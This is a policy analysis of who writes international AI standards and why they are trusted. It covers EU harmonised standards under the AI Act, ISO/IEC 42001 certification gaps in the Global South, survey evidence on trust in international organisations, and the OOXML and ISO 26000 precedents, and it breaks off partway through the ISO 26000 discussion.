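The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them. If the Commission approves the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. Systems built to the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers,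 as the Commission notes in its request for the standards. A company may ignore the standard, but few will want to, because they would then have to show in some other way that they comply with the law.

A joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, drafts the AI standards. The national bodies that take part come from the EU and some of its neighbours, including Britain, Norway and Turkey. No country in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America or South Asia has a vote.

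The work is late. According to a presentation from the Council of the European Union, the Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2026, when the high-risk requirements were due to apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a standard with a positive enquiry vote could skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary, and says that JTC 21 will then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. This reduces throughput legitimacy, since a national body can make a good objection and still see the text published unchanged.

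The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for AI providers, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October. Other important standards were still at the enquiry stage in May 2026, including one on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and one on cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*), which is listed for publication in January 2027.

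The EU postponed part of its AI Act partly because a private committee was slow to draft the standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the delay in preparing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requirements for standalone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that other high-risk deadlines have moved to August 2028.

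JTC 21 can build on existing international standards. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, CEN can adopt finished ISO standards, or the two organisations can develop a text together and vote on it in parallel. IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement. CEN and CENELEC have adopted several SC 42 standards this way, including the one on terminology and ISO/IEC 23894, the risk guidance that the Nigerian regulator is considering. But JTC 21 is now writing a separate risk management standard for the AI Act, probably because ISO/IEC 23894 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This is a useful precedent for Nigeria, since European countries have plenty of influence in SC 42 and still did not think its guidance was enough for their law.

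CEN is a regional body, so a purely European standard creates no duty under Article 2.4. It could create one if ISO adopted it, which the Vienna Agreement makes fairly easy.

### The objection to delegation

*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, argues that the EU has handed important decisions to bodies with too few democratic checks. According to the paper, over half the members of the joint committee represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. It also describes limited transparency, little public oversight and high costs of taking part. The paper does not object to delegation itself, citing central banks as a precedent, but it finds serious shortcomings in the EU's approach. It judges delegation by whether the experts are independent of vested interests, reason well from a wide enough range of expertise, and face enough democratic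 accountability to balance their technical authority.

The objection is strongest when a standard settles a question that is not purely technical. Someone has to decide, for example, how much worse a hiring system may perform for one group of applicants than for another, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

Defenders of the system can reply that many of the people who know how AI systems fail work for the companies that build them, and that a standard written without them might be impossible to apply. National bodies, not companies, vote on the drafts that go out to enquiry. The European Commission has the last word, and in its *General FAQ* it promises a substantive review of each standard before it publishes a reference to it. When the European Ombudsman asked about this review, and about how transparent and inclusive the drafting is, the Commission described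 the same procedure. JTC 21 has also set up a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, a European consumer organisation, took part in EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

The Commission's review is a real check, because it can refuse to publish the reference. But the review comes after the drafters have made most of the choices, and a refusal would have left companies without a standard when the programme was already late. Expertise is a good reason to have company engineers on the committee, but a weaker reason for them to be in the majority, because companies are not the main source of knowledge about discrimination or about what happens when a welfare office relies on software.

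The European Commission reviews the standards that support the AI Act, but it answers to the European Parliament, so its review is less reassuring for people outside Europe. A Kenyan company that sells hiring software in Germany, for example, still has to meet the Act's requirements. Huawei, presumably through its European offices, has more access to the drafting of the standards than the Kenyan government does.

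### Paying to read a standard

Fort points out that the prices ISO and IEC charge for their standards limit how widely the benefits can spread. The World Bank describes ISO's sales and membership fees as ways to recover the cost of its secretariat in Geneva.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the publishers' commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the Commission. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them.

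The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, and it covers only texts that the EU has made harmonised standards, which excludes ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 should have been covered since October 2026. Even for covered standards, the EU's law on access to documents gives a right of access only to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the EU. The institutions may grant access to others, but a software company in Accra, for example, has no right to it.

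If Nigeria made ISO/IEC 23894 compulsory, the same argument would apply there, because companies would have to pay to find out what the law requires of them. But making all standards free could make it harder for ISO's poorest members to take part. Their national standards bodies also earn money by selling standards, and ISO might raise membership fees to replace its own lost sales. Free access would then improve throughput legitimacy but weaken input legitimacy, unless governments or donors replaced the lost income.

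### How certification works

A standard can bind a company even when no law requires it. Suppose a bank in Nairobi buys AI software only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO does not issue certificates, so a supplier that wants the contract hires a certification body to audit its documents and practices. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that the certification body is competent.

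Certification bodies must follow rules too. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for auditors of AI management systems to the general ones for certifiers of management systems. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists it among the requirements for certifiers seeking accreditation in the United States. Accreditation bodies also recognise each other's work, and 99 of them are members of the IAF, their international forum. Since January 2026, a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has combined the IAF's functions with those of its counterpart for laboratories, according to TRECCERT, a certification company. In principle, the bank in Nairobi should therefore be able to accept a certificate issued under British accreditation.

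Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, explains that the standard requires policies, roles and risk controls and does not assess individual tools. A company that meets these requirements can still sell a chatbot that helps fraudsters in Hausa, so the certificate shows less than the bank might assume.

### Where the certifiers are

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, July 2026) reports that the Global North has nearly all the accreditation bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, the certification bodies they accredit and the organizations certified so far. It describes minimal documented uptake in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and most of South and Southeast Asia, but gives no counts. Eticas, which published the paper, carries out AI audits and might gain from more demand for them. But announcements by certifiers and accreditors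 fit the pattern. BSI has accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026). Lagonsin (2026) reports that the joint accreditor of Australia and New Zealand had approved just four certifiers worldwide by September.

India may be the first large exception. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form the Indian accreditor can use to check certifiers against the 2025 rules. This suggests that the gap exists partly because accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is only a few years old everywhere.

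Other kinds of AI auditing are just as scarce, though. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments, published over ten years, of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, and a 2024 British government study identified 524 firms in the United Kingdom that sell AI assurance.

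Mutual recognition makes this less of a barrier, because the Nairobi supplier can hire a foreign certifier. But it will probably pay foreign prices, and the auditors may not know Kenyan law or speak Swahili. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves a lot to judgement, so auditors decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment, and they are forming their habits of judgement at companies in rich countries. If Nigeria made certification compulsory today, most companies would have to go abroad to get it, and foreign auditors would decide whether they had done enough about risks in Nigeria.

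## Why people trust a standards body

A bank in Nairobi that demands an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from its suppliers may never have read the standard. It relies on the auditor, the accreditor that checked the auditor, and ISO's reputation. Fort thinks ISO's standing as a trusted organisation with more than 24,500 standards gives SC 42 "great legitimacy". The total has since passed 25,000, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

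Fort gives no data on who trusts ISO, and a count of standards measures how much ISO has published, not how well it works. But the argument is plausible once one spells out the steps:

1. ISO publishes standards that turn out to be useful.
2. The people who use them come to think well of ISO.
3. When ISO publishes a new standard, they accept it without examining it closely.
4. Many organisations adopt it.
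5. Wide use improves ISO's reputation, and the next standard starts with an advantage.

The third step matters most here, because a regulator that examined every new text in full would not need to rely on ISO's reputation. Even a standards body with a long history can lose trust. The ITU, which dates from 1865, has lost some major American companies, and ISO lost some trust in the fight over OOXML.

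### How adoption can replace participation

*Standardization Cycles* (Botzem and Dobusch, 2012) examines how the later steps work by comparing Microsoft Windows with international accounting standards, neither of which comes from ISO. It describes standard-setting as a cycle. People who take part in the drafting are more willing to adopt the result, and each adoption makes the standard more useful to others because they can share a format with more people. The standard-setter then revises its text from a stronger position than it had the first time.

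Botzem and Dobusch count the usefulness of a widely adopted standard as output legitimacy, which a standard can have without doing its job. If every Nigerian bank accepts the same chatbot certificate, for example, the banks spend less on comparing suppliers. That gives the standard some output legitimacy even if certified chatbots still help fraudsters who write in Hausa.

The International Accounting Standards Board began as a federation of national professional associations. Its early standards combined different national rules so loosely that they satisfied neither lawmakers nor investors. The standards took more than 25 years to spread worldwide, and by then the Board had narrowed its rules to suit capital markets and cut its decision-making body from over 50 people to 14. The EU made the standards mandatory from 2005, the World Bank pressed borrowing countries to adopt them, and some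 banks and stock exchanges required them by contract even where the law did not.

Microsoft also started with a partner, relying on IBM until its software was widespread enough to succeed without IBM's help. Many customers then stayed with Windows without particularly liking it, because switching was expensive. Munich, Vienna and Berlin all tried to move to open-source software, but by 2011 only Munich was still going ahead.

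According to Botzem and Dobusch, output legitimacy partly replaced input legitimacy in both cases. This is uncomfortable for countries that want more of a say, because a standards body needs broad participation most while it is still trying to get its standards adopted, and may feel less need for it afterwards. ISO as a whole passed that stage long ago, but SC 42 may not have, since few organisations in Africa, Latin America or South Asia hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate yet. If so, countries that want more of a say probably have more bargaining power now than they will in ten years.

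These two cases may be an imperfect guide to ISO. Both are successes, so they can't show how often a standard with broad participation fails to spread. ISO also can't reduce the number of voters as the Accounting Board did, because its rules give every full member a vote. And wide adoption did not permanently settle the question of the Accounting Board's legitimacy. After the financial crisis, the European Parliament and small businesses complained that the Board was unaccountable, and it acquired a new supervisory body that includes regulators.

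### Who does the trusting

Regulators, companies, auditors and the public all rely on standards, but their reliance is not equally good evidence of trust.

A regulator that adopts an ISO standard may trust ISO or may just want protection from a trade complaint. The accounting case is more informative because governments were free to refuse the standards, and many did for years. Most Anglo-American countries would enforce them only after the Board became an independent private organisation. A small group of experts won their support, not a wider range of members. European drafters also examined ISO/IEC 23894 closely before deciding that the AI Act needed something else. Regulators with enough staff seem to examine a standard when a lot depends on it. Nigeria's regulator has less capacity to do this, so it has more reason to rely on reputation.

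A shared standard is useful to companies whatever its quality, so a firm can want one without having a view on whether ISO's text is the best available. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, welcomed international convergence on AI standards because it can reduce fragmentation and the burden of compliance.

The behaviour of auditors shows even less about whether they trust a standards body. An auditor whose client wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to apply that standard, whatever she thinks of it. It would still be useful to ask auditors what they think, because they see which clauses change what companies do and which only produce paperwork.

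People affected by AI systems, such as job applicants, usually don't choose the standard and may never hear of it. The sociologists Göran Ahrne and Nils Brunsson, whom Botzem and Dobusch quote, observe that organisations often provoke protests but standards rarely do. This could mean the public is content with standards, but it could equally mean that few people know which standards apply to them. Political scientists have better evidence on what the public thinks of other international organisations.

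### What the survey experiments found

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested whether people care more about how an international organisation works (its procedure) or about what it achieves (its performance). In late 2016 they surveyed 1,586 people in Germany, 1,393 in the United States, 1,384 in South Africa and 1,358 in the Philippines.

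Each participant was randomly assigned to a control group or to one of six groups that read a one-sentence description of an organisation, for example that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) "responds on time to financial crises". Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The survey repeated this for the United Nations (UN) on military conflict, the UN on climate change and the IMF. The table shows how much each kind of description raised average confidence compared with the control group.

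| Quality | Procedure | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Open decision-making: +0.425 | Benefits for democracy within countries: +0.528 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decision-making: +0.460 | Effective problem-solving: +0.368 |
| Fair | Equal say in decisions: +0.256 | Equal distribution of benefits: +0.383 |

All six effects are statistically significant. The three procedural effects average 0.38 and the three performance effects 0.43, so neither kind is clearly larger. The largest effect is about the size of the control group's gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF, though all six look small on an 11-point scale. Dellmuth and colleagues expect repeated exposure in real life to matter more than one sentence in a survey.

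The result for an equal say is the most relevant to ISO, whose rules give each full member one vote. An equal say had the smallest effect of the six, and no significant effect for any of the three organisations taken separately. This is some evidence against the idea that equal votes are the main source of public trust. People may still care about equality between countries, because the sentence about an equal say may have been weak, or respondents may have doubted it.

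The results also varied by organisation and issue. For the IMF, every description except the one about an equal say raised confidence significantly. For the UN on conflict, only the two democratic ones did, and for the UN on climate change, none did. One explanation Dellmuth and colleagues consider is that people judge more powerful organisations by more criteria.

In the working paper *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) examined power directly. They described a fictional climate conference of 190 countries to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Participants read that the conference decided either by consensus or by majority, and that its decisions either needed approval from national legislatures or took effect automatically. The experiment did not test procedure against performance, although some accounts of the literature group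 it with one that did.

On average, participants found the more powerful versions of the conference neither more nor less legitimate than the weaker ones, but the estimates are imprecise. Compared with the weakest version, the strongest could have made Americans anywhere from 5 percentage points less likely to 13 points more likely to agree that the conference served an important role. The experiment therefore can't rule out that ISO would lose a little trust if governments made more of its AI standards compulsory.

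Anderson and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the conference's procedure and performance. Those who agreed that it was undemocratic scored 0.55 lower on a combined legitimacy scale than those who disagreed, and those who thought it too ineffective scored 0.40 lower than those who did not. Most people scored between about −2 and 1 on this scale. These are correlations, and people who already disliked the conference may have agreed with any criticism of it. Of those who thought the conference democratic, 65 percent cited its voting rule, while 39 percent of those who thought it undemocratic said that business interests dominated the negotiations. ISO's equal votes might reassure the first group, but the company experts in its working groups would worry the second.

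A good process may also make people more patient with disappointing results. In three survey experiments on air pollution across European borders, with 3,000 people each in Germany and the United Kingdom, people tolerated poor outcomes less when the process was also poor, but the prospect of better outcomes hardly changed how they judged the process. A body that has to standardise a technology before anyone fully understands it will make mistakes, so it has a practical reason to run a fair process.

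### From the public to the regulator

None of these experiments asked about ISO or had participants choose a standard. A regulator in Abuja who is choosing one can read the text, consult lawyers and ask a colleague in Accra how it has worked there, and she may have to defend her choice to a minister. Most survey participants had only a sentence or a page to go on. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, about a fifth of the Americans got at least one question about the conference's rules wrong even with a second attempt.

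Knowledge and interest may also affect how people respond to an organisation's power. Among Americans who were extremely interested in international politics, the most powerful version of the conference increased agreement that it should continue to make decisions by between 13 and 70 percentage points. The effect did not appear on the other main measure of legitimacy or among Germans, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, specialists may welcome an organisation with the power to get things done, while the general public is indifferent to that power.

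Dellmuth and colleagues measured "confidence", which may not be the same thing as legitimacy. Anderson and colleagues think the two differ, because someone could be confident that Stalin's regime would carry out its plans without thinking that it used its authority appropriately. Similarly, a regulator might be confident that ISO will publish on time but doubt that it should decide how much risk Nigerians ought to accept.

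The sizes of the effects are therefore weak evidence about regulators. The broader finding, that people care about both procedure and results, probably applies to them better. Political scientists have suggested that elites also judge international organisations by how democratic, effective and fair those organisations seem, so officials may differ less from the public than one might expect.

### From shipping containers to AI

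ISO earned much of its reputation on standards for things like screw threads and shipping containers. If a container doesn't lock onto the crane, port workers find out the same day, everyone agrees that it has failed, and the result is the same in Mombasa as in Rotterdam. If ISO had got the dimensions wrong, shipping companies would have noticed and blamed the standard.

A committee writing a standard for hiring software has to decide what is fair. It can't settle that by measurement, and ISO's experience with containers doesn't help much either. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second meet the employer's criteria. A perfectly accurate system selects those 60 and 30. A standard that required equal selection rates, say 45 from each group, would force the system to reject 15 qualified people from the first group and accept 15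 unqualified people from the second. A standard that required only accuracy would leave the gap in place, along with whatever unequal schooling produced it.

Failures are also harder to see. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects usually learns only that she didn't get the job. Unless someone collects results from many employers, the standard can fail for years without anyone connecting the failure to ISO. Reputation then no longer depends on usefulness, because a bad standard could spread as widely as a good one and seem just as successful.

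Failures in AI standards would hardly show up in ISO's overall record. The 59 standards that ISO credits to SC 42 make up about 0.24 percent of ISO's 25,000. Even if all of them were useless, the share of good standards in the collection would fall by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone deciding whether to trust SC 42 has to look at its own work, most of which is only a few years old.

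The technical basis for AI standards is also less settled. A committee on screws can take the measurement of length for granted, but the international network of AI safety institutes finished its first guidance on choosing benchmarks only in July 2026. National standards bodies also rely on outside experts for AI, and Fort warns that this can give industry too much influence.

Some of ISO's reputation carries over to AI. It knows how to collect comments from dozens of countries, reconcile them and keep its definitions consistent, and these skills matter as much for AI as for shipping containers. Trust seems most justified for a terminology standard such as ISO/IEC 22989, since a vocabulary is useful largely because people share it. The closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO 9001, the quality management standard, whose benefits are also harder to observe than those of standardized containers.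 ISO's past success is weak evidence that it can set a threshold for how much discrimination by an AI system is acceptable.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2025), a group of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, argues that standards have traditionally focused on engineering and paid limited attention to wider social effects. It says that some AI standards refer to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. This wording makes a standard easier for countries with different laws to accept, but people in a country with weaker laws can then get much less protection from the same standard.

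### When trust is undeserved

People who rely on a standards body's reputation can end up trusting one that doesn't deserve it. Suppose one bank in Lagos accepts a chatbot certificate because it knows the ISO name. A second bank accepts it partly because the first did, and after a few years 50 banks accept it. To the next bank, this looks like 50 independent judgements in the standard's favour, although nobody has tested a certified chatbot in Hausa. Wide use has made the standard seem legitimate without adding any evidence that it works.

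A defender of ISO can reply that nobody can check everything. The same banks rely on reputation when they buy lifts or fire doors, and it would be strange to call that irrational. Relying on reputation is reasonable if the track record is real, covers similar work and can be checked independently, because someone will then eventually notice if the body gets careless. Not every user has to do the checking. If one university in Kano tested ten certified chatbots and published the results, it would help all 50 banks.

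This reply seems right for lifts but only partly right for AI. Independent checks are possible in principle, but most Global Majority countries have had few of them, and the price of ISO's standards makes it harder for outsiders to find out what a certificate is supposed to guarantee. The Nigerian regulator could reasonably adopt ISO/IEC 23894 as a starting point based on ISO's reputation, and spend the money it saves on finding out whether companies that follow the guidance cause less harm. It would be less reasonable to rely on ISO's reputation instead of doing that work.

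Checking is also limited because tests in Kano can't determine how much fraud Nigerians should accept in exchange for cheaper banking. A good technical record gives ISO little right to decide that for anyone.

### The Seoul Statement

ISO, IEC and the ITU have acknowledged that AI standards raise social as well as technical questions. On 2 December 2025, at a summit in South Korea, they issued the Seoul Statement, which ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces in full. In it, the three organisations make four commitments:

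- to "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions in standards development", meaning attention to how AI interacts with people and society;
- to "deepen the understanding of the interplay between international standards and human rights";
- to "strengthen an inclusive, dynamic multistakeholder community" that develops and applies the standards;
- to "enhance public-private collaboration on AI capacity building".

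This is a sensible list, and the first two items address the areas where ISO's older record helps least. But the wording is cautious. Deepening one's understanding of human rights is much less than protecting them, and a committee could do it by holding a workshop. The statement contains no deadlines, targets or budget, and names nobody to check on progress. It also describes the existing process as "inclusive, collaborative, and consensus-based", so it is hard to tell what the third commitment would change.

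ISO announced that more than 300 participants from 65 countries would attend the summit, but ITU later counted about 270 from 49 countries. ISO alone has 170 national members.

GNI, which took part, called the statement an important first step and said the task now was to turn it into standards that protect rights. The ITU's January 2026 report to its standardisation advisory group set out the commitments but gave no timetable for meeting them. The open calls for convenors that ISO and IEC introduced in October 2026 would serve the third commitment, whether or not the two bodies had the statement in mind.

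The clearest test will be whether SC 42's next standard on hiring or welfare software sets out what a company owes the people it assesses, instead of referring to local law. If it does, ISO will have begun to build a record on social questions that outsiders can check. A regulator could look for this in the enquiry draft before deciding whether to vote for it.

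## Why broad national participation is thought to make a standard legitimate

When Nigeria votes on an AI standard, it helps decide the standard's content. Many people think its vote also makes the standard more legitimate, and that votes from 60 countries do this better than votes from 20. There are at least four arguments for this view. They start from different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

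### Consent

The most familiar argument is that countries have to follow only what they helped to make:

1. An international rule binds a country only if the country has agreed to it, or to the procedure behind it.
2. Countries agree to a standard by taking part in drafting it and voting on it.
3. So the more countries take part, the more countries have a duty to follow the standard.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject the first premise. They were writing about bodies such as the WTO and the IMF, but most of their reasoning also applies to ISO. In their view, a legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply even with rules they dislike, and they doubt that the agreement of states can supply this reason. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. Agreement also has to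 be reasonably voluntary, and a weak state suffers badly if it stays out of the WTO. Nigeria can turn down an ISO standard more easily than it can leave the WTO, but trade law and foreign customers can make refusal harmful there too.

The second premise also has a problem, because a national standards body may not be part of the government, and its delegates may speak for companies. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the public's influence fades as the chain of delegation gets longer. In ISO, the chain can run from Kenyan voters to their government, then to the Kenya Bureau of Standards, its mirror committee and finally an engineer who works for a bank. It is hard to say that Kenyans have agreed to whatever she accepts.

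Buchanan and Keohane don't discard consent altogether. They would presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it. But they also ask for more:

- The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violations of basic human rights.
- It must bring benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- Its conduct must match its own procedures and stated goals.
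- It must give outsiders the information they need to check all this and to challenge its goals.

The first three conditions are matters of degree, and an institution can occasionally be legitimate without meeting all of them. The list does not include participation by everyone affected. ISO has little trouble getting the consent of democracies, but the prices it charges for standards make the last condition harder to meet. On this view, ISO might gain more legitimacy by letting a Kenyan consumer group read a hiring standard for free than by adding another dozen voting members.

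### Affected interests

One can also argue for broad participation without appealing to agreement, on the grounds that people who bear the effects of a decision should have a say in it. An AI standard can affect people in almost any country, so people almost everywhere should have a say in it. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led body, makes a similar point about the risks of AI in general, from which "no nation can remain unaffected". The report also recommends a framework centred on the United Nations, but that requires further argument, because a say could also mean a vote in ISO, a public comment or a right to complain.

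This argument is a better explanation than consent of why rich democracies shouldn't write standards alone. Buchanan and Keohane point out that democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. If every government in Western Europe approved a hiring standard that harmed applicants in Nairobi, those applicants could not vote any of them out.

But one vote per country is an odd way to give people a say. Luxembourg and India each have one vote in ISO, though India has roughly 2,000 times as many people. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, raises a related problem for the philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose theory implies that international law is illegitimate if votes on it are equal but stakes in it are not.

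The obvious alternatives to equal votes look worse, though. If ISO weighted votes by population, India and China would together have about 35 percent of the votes, enough to block any draft. If it weighted them by economic output, the United States could come close to blocking a draft alone. Equal votes also offset some of the advantage that large countries have in the working groups. The objection does show that an ISO ballot is a poor measure of world opinion, since a draft could pass by 60 votes to 10 even if more than half of humanity lived in the ten countries that opposed it.

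### Knowledge

The third argument is that broad participation improves the text of a standard. Drafters make assumptions about language, infrastructure and law without noticing them. People who live elsewhere are more likely to notice, so a committee with members from more places should find more faults before it publishes the standard. Okolo and Raji argue that AI systems trained on Western data often fail to account for local conditions and practices. A test based on the same Western experience can easily miss those failures.

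Suppose SC 42 drafts a safety test for medical chatbots with 200 descriptions of emergencies, such as heavy bleeding after childbirth. A chatbot passes if it tells the user to call an ambulance in at least 190 of them. Experts from Germany, Japan and Canada see nothing wrong with this. But in a rural district where the nearest ambulance is three hours away, that advice is almost worthless. A useful chatbot would explain how to slow the bleeding and how to reach the nearest clinic, yet it might fail the test, while a chatbot that only repeats the emergency number would pass. A nurse from the district could spot the mistake in minutes without knowing anything about machine learning.

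A simple model shows how much adding countries might help a committee catch a flaw in a draft standard. Suppose delegates from one country in ten would recognise the flaw if they checked the draft against conditions at home. If all *n* countries on a randomly chosen committee check the draft, the chance that at least one catches the flaw is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If each country has only a one-in-four chance of checking the draft properly, the chance falls to 1 − 0.975ⁿ.

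| Countries in the committee | Chance of catching the flaw if all check | If each has a one-in-four chance of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 40% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 78% |

A committee of twenty countries, most of which don't check a draft standard, is about as likely to find a flaw in it as a committee of five that all do. Countries also don't join committees at random, so the members may all be likely to miss the same flaw. For example, twenty countries with good ambulance services could all check carefully and still miss a flaw that matters mainly where those services are poor.

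Critics object that a country can attend without having any influence. A country that receives every draft and abstains in every ballot adds nothing to what the committee knows. One reply is that poorer countries have often had influence once they were involved. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that Global South countries have helped to shape multilateral rules, for example by insisting that public health matters more than intellectual property. This is a fair reply to the claim that such countries are bound to be ignored, but it is weaker evidence about ISO, because governments negotiating a treaty can refuse to sign, while an expert in a working group has to persuade people.

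A committee could also test for flaws it already suspects by paying for trials in unfamiliar places instead of recruiting members from them. But the experts from Germany, Japan and Canada would not have thought to commission a trial on ambulances, so someone from outside their circle would have had to suggest it.

### Protection against capture

A standard that favours one company at everyone else's expense has a weak claim to be followed. A company that wants such a standard has to win votes for it, and it needs more votes if more countries take part, such as 60 out of 90 rather than six out of nine. If every vote is equally hard to win, broad participation makes it harder for a company to capture the standard. The same applies to a powerful state. Capture is a realistic danger in AI, where, according to Okolo and Raji, a few mostly American and Chinese companies already set de facto standards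 for other countries.

But broad participation can also make capture easier, because some votes are much easier to win than others. A national body with no AI specialists may welcome an expert, a briefing and a ready-made position from a multinational's local office. A company that can't get six votes out of nine might get 26 out of 39 once 30 members of this kind have joined.

More members can also slow a committee down, or leave it with a text that contains only what no member objects to. Fort expects a globally inclusive process to respond slowly to changes in AI. This is a serious drawback when models change every few months, though a slower standard can still save time overall if dozens of regulators don't have to rewrite it later. Whether removing a requirement weakens a standard depends partly on who would have had to pay to meet it. For example, a requirement to hire an accredited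 auditor is much harder to meet in a country that has none.

ISO has tried broad participation on two controversial subjects outside AI, with very different results.

### The fight over OOXML

In December 2006 the industry association Ecma International submitted Microsoft's format for office documents, Office Open XML (OOXML), to JTC 1, the committee that now oversees SC 42. Some governments wanted to buy only software that used standard formats, so Microsoft had a lot to gain. Ecma used the "fast track", a procedure for texts that industry has already written, so national bodies received a finished document of about 6,000 pages. ISO already had a standard for the same purpose, the Open Document Format. Google (2007), which supported that rival format, pointed out that the Open Document Format had passed by 23 votes to none.

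In the months before the OOXML vote closed, the number of P-members in JTC 1 rose from 30 to 41. Most of the newcomers voted yes, and opponents suspected that Microsoft had encouraged them to join. Sweden's national body cancelled its yes vote because one participant had voted twice, and Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partner companies incentives to take part.

The draft still failed in the September 2007 ballot. EDRi's *OOXML* (2007), a report by a European digital rights network, puts the result at 53 percent of P-members' votes in favour and 26 percent of all votes against, so OOXML missed both thresholds. More than 45,000 people had signed a petition against it. Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) instead stressed the breadth of support, announcing that 51 ISO members, or 74 percent of those whose votes counted, supported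 the format. That is 51 votes to 18, so one opponent changing sides would have been enough to meet the limit on negative votes, but not the two-thirds requirement for P-members.

National bodies had sent in 3,500 comments, which raised just over 1,000 issues without the duplicates. Delegates had five days in Geneva in February 2008 to deal with them, or less than two and a half minutes per issue at eight hours a day. According to ISO (2008), delegates discussed the issues that national bodies considered most important, such as accessibility and date formats, and settled the rest by voting. National bodies then had 30 days to change their positions. This time 75 percent of P-members' votes were in favour and 14 percent of all votes were against, so OOXML passed.

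Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over how ISO and IEC had run the fast track and the Geneva meeting. To go further, an appeal needed support from two-thirds of the members of the ISO and IEC technical boards. None of the appeals got it, and in August 2008 the boards cleared the standard for publication. It came out that November as ISO/IEC 29500. Shortly after the appeals failed, officials from six countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela, declared that governments could no longer assume an ISO/IEC standard was suitable for their own use.

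This process was formally very broad, since national bodies from 104 countries could vote. But they joined it when the text was already complete, and the sponsor had an obvious interest in who took part. The changes made after the first vote probably give the result some legitimacy, and they would not have happened if the opponents had not taken part. Buchanan and Keohane's condition that conduct should match stated procedures seems the most relevant here. ISO and IEC could say that they had followed their rules, but it is hard to call the outcome a considered agreement when delegates have two minutes for an issue.

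Venezuela was among the countries that joined the committee late, and it voted yes in 2007, but it voted no in 2008 and then appealed. Its reversal complicates the claim that the committee was packed with Microsoft's supporters, because it shows that a country that joins late, even with a company's encouragement, can still come to its own view.

### ISO 26000 on social responsibility

ISO used a very different process for ISO 26000, its guidance on how organisations should treat workers, consumers, communities and the environment. Diller (2012) describes this process in detail in *Private Standardization in Public International Lawmaking*. Diller is fairly critical of ISO, and was a legal adviser at the International Labour Organization (ILO), which had negotiated a special role in the project.

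ISO gave the leadership jointly to the Brazilian and Swedish national bodies. It divided participants into six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group for research, services and others. Each country could nominate up to six experts, if possible one from each group. ISO's announcement, reproduced in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *ISO 26000 for CSR approved for publication*, lists experts and observers from 99 countries, 69 of them developing, and from 42 organisations. ISO put the total at some 400 people, while Diller counts about 450 experts and several hundred observers. They met eight times between 2005 and 2010 and worked through more than 25,000 comments (ISO 2010).

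The participants decided what the standard should cover at their early meetings, before they formed groups to draft it. Even so, they nearly failed to agree.

| Ballot | P-members' votes in favour | Negative votes, of all cast |
|---|---|---|
| OOXML, September 2007 | 53% | 26% |
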